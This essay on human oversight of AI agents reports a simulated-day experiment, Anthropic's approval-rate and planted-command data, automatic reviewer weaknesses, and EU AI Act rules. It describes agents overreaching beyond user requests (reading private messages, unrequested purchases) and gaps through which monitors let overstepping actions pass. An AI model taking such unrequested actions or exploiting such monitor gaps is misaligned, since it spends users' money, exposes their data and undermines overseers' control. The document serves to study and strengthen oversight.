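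Every participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

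| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Writing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with a screening model. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

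The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent made its request, and then they usually said yes. Participants in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task, but only 10 of the 35 participants set one.

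It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more requests. This is partly because participants with a "never" rule received no requests of that kind, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach actions went ahead in this group, including those nobody was asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. Perhaps writing a cautious-looking rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

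Approving overreach is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have been glad of the help. When that call is excluded, the rules group still approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% and 40% in the other two groups. A bigger weakness is that 19 of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. The day was also simulated, so no one's real money or messages were involved.

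Participants' own ratings did not reveal the weaker protection. All three groups reported high control, and their ratings of control and understanding did not differ reliably.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Discussions of careless approval often cite Anthropic's figure that people who use Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. It comes from a 2026 engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which does not explain how Anthropic calculated it. By August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

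An approval rate doesn't show whether people understand what they approve, because it depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average she stops about one dangerous request. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

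Anthropic also ran an experiment of this kind with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures are much better evidence of poor review than the approval rate, though they don't show whether testers failed to read the command or read it and missed the danger. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and nobody asked how confident they were.

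A separate model, reviewing the same commands, blocked 89% of them. The company had a commercial interest in this result, as it has since made the automatic review the default for most individual and small-team users. The reviewing model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the designers feared that a persuasive explanation might lead it to a bad decision. It performed worse when they included the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. Human overseers share this problem, and they often read little besides the agent's explanations.

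Automatic review has its own gaps. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. In those cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes that automatic review is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It also looks for harmful actions, not bad work, and lets the agent edit files within a project unchecked, so a billing function that ignores refunds would pass. An overseer who doesn't know about these gaps could overrate the automatic reviewer instead of herself.

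Software could also learn from the overseer's past decisions. Yan suggests that after an overseer has repeatedly approved actions for the same recipient, the system might offer a narrow rule for the overseer to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The warning seems justified, because a tired overseer may well approve the suggested rule too.

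### Changing the job around the overseer

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that companies ask too much of the individual user. An overseer needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, and be able to control it and intervene in time, so a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it. They recommend giving people responsibility for oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires, because otherwise the overseer mainly serves to take the blame.

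Mitchell and colleagues focus more on the job's effects over time, arguing that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight needs. They say companies should rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and help them maintain their knowledge of the work. Both papers make a reasonable case, but their recommendations are based on fieldwork and earlier research, not on trials.

A company could require overseers to requalify whenever the agent changes, with planted faults as a routine test. This would stop them from relying on what they learned about an older version. But nobody seems to have tried this, and agents change quickly. Anthropic noted in its August article that a competitor had updated its automatic reviewer the week before, which might change the results of a comparison made in July. Full requalification at that pace is impractical, so most updates would call for only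 a brief retest. A certificate could also give overseers another reason to feel sure of themselves.

A second reviewer provides protection even if the first is overconfident, though the company must pay for both reviews. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) suggests requiring approval from a third party where the same agent could both write a change and merge it into the main program. The coding study gives a rough idea of the benefit. If two programmers had worked separately on each task with a silent defect, each with the average chance of fixing it, at least one would have succeeded about 59% of the time, compared with 39% for one programmer. On the hardest task, the chance would have risen only from 8% to 16%, because reviewers tend to miss the same faults. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, since people tend to agree with a judgement they have already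 seen.

Making actions reversible reduces the harm from a mistaken approval, whatever the overseer believes. Developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues already consider whether an action can be undone, and the researchers suggest including this in permission requests. A company can also have the agent work on copies, save drafts instead of sending messages, and keep backups that the agent can't delete. This is probably the most dependable measure here, because it works even when everyone is tired. But someone still has to notice the fault. A company can restore a deleted file as soon as a user complains, but it may send wrong bills for months before anyone discovers that its billing program ignores refunds.

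With protected practice time, overseers regularly do some of the work without an agent. This should help them keep the skills they need to recognise faults, and it might also remind them of what they have forgotten. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who wrote or adapted their own code recognised it far better than those who left the editing to an agent. But the study covered only a single session, and nobody has shown that practice helps professional overseers catch more faults. Half a day of practice a week would also take up a tenth of a person's working time.

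### When extra checks become routine

Companies use agents to save time, and every check reduces the time saved. A two-minute question before each approval would take a developer who reviews 20 changes a day more than three hours a week. Passi and Singh acknowledge that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had already settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

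An even more serious objection is that repetition can defeat the purpose of the check. Testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands as they received more requests. Overseers could similarly take less care with comprehension questions as they answer more of them, and a record of correct answers would then make careless approvals look well informed. A display that marks requirements as met can also raise confidence without improving accuracy.

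These objections apply more strongly to checking everything than to making a few well-placed checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its individual permission requests. People may think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, although plans also give them more to disagree with. A sensible compromise is to approve routine, reversible actions automatically and save the named check and the second reviewer for actions that are hard to undo or whose faults would be hard to notice. The company would then need to plant occasional faults among those decisions to see whether the checks still work after six months.

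### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it doesn't cover most coding agents. Developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their relevant capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override it, and intervene.

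The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies therefore need to check which date now applies to their systems.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but it includes no test of whether they do. A developer could plausibly try to meet this requirement with clear instructions and a well-designed screen, and an overseer could read both and still overestimate her understanding. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general, which list what overseers must do but include little about whether they realistically can. A company that wants better evidence will have to go beyond the article's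 wording and record how many planted faults its overseers find.

The Act requires a second opinion for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.
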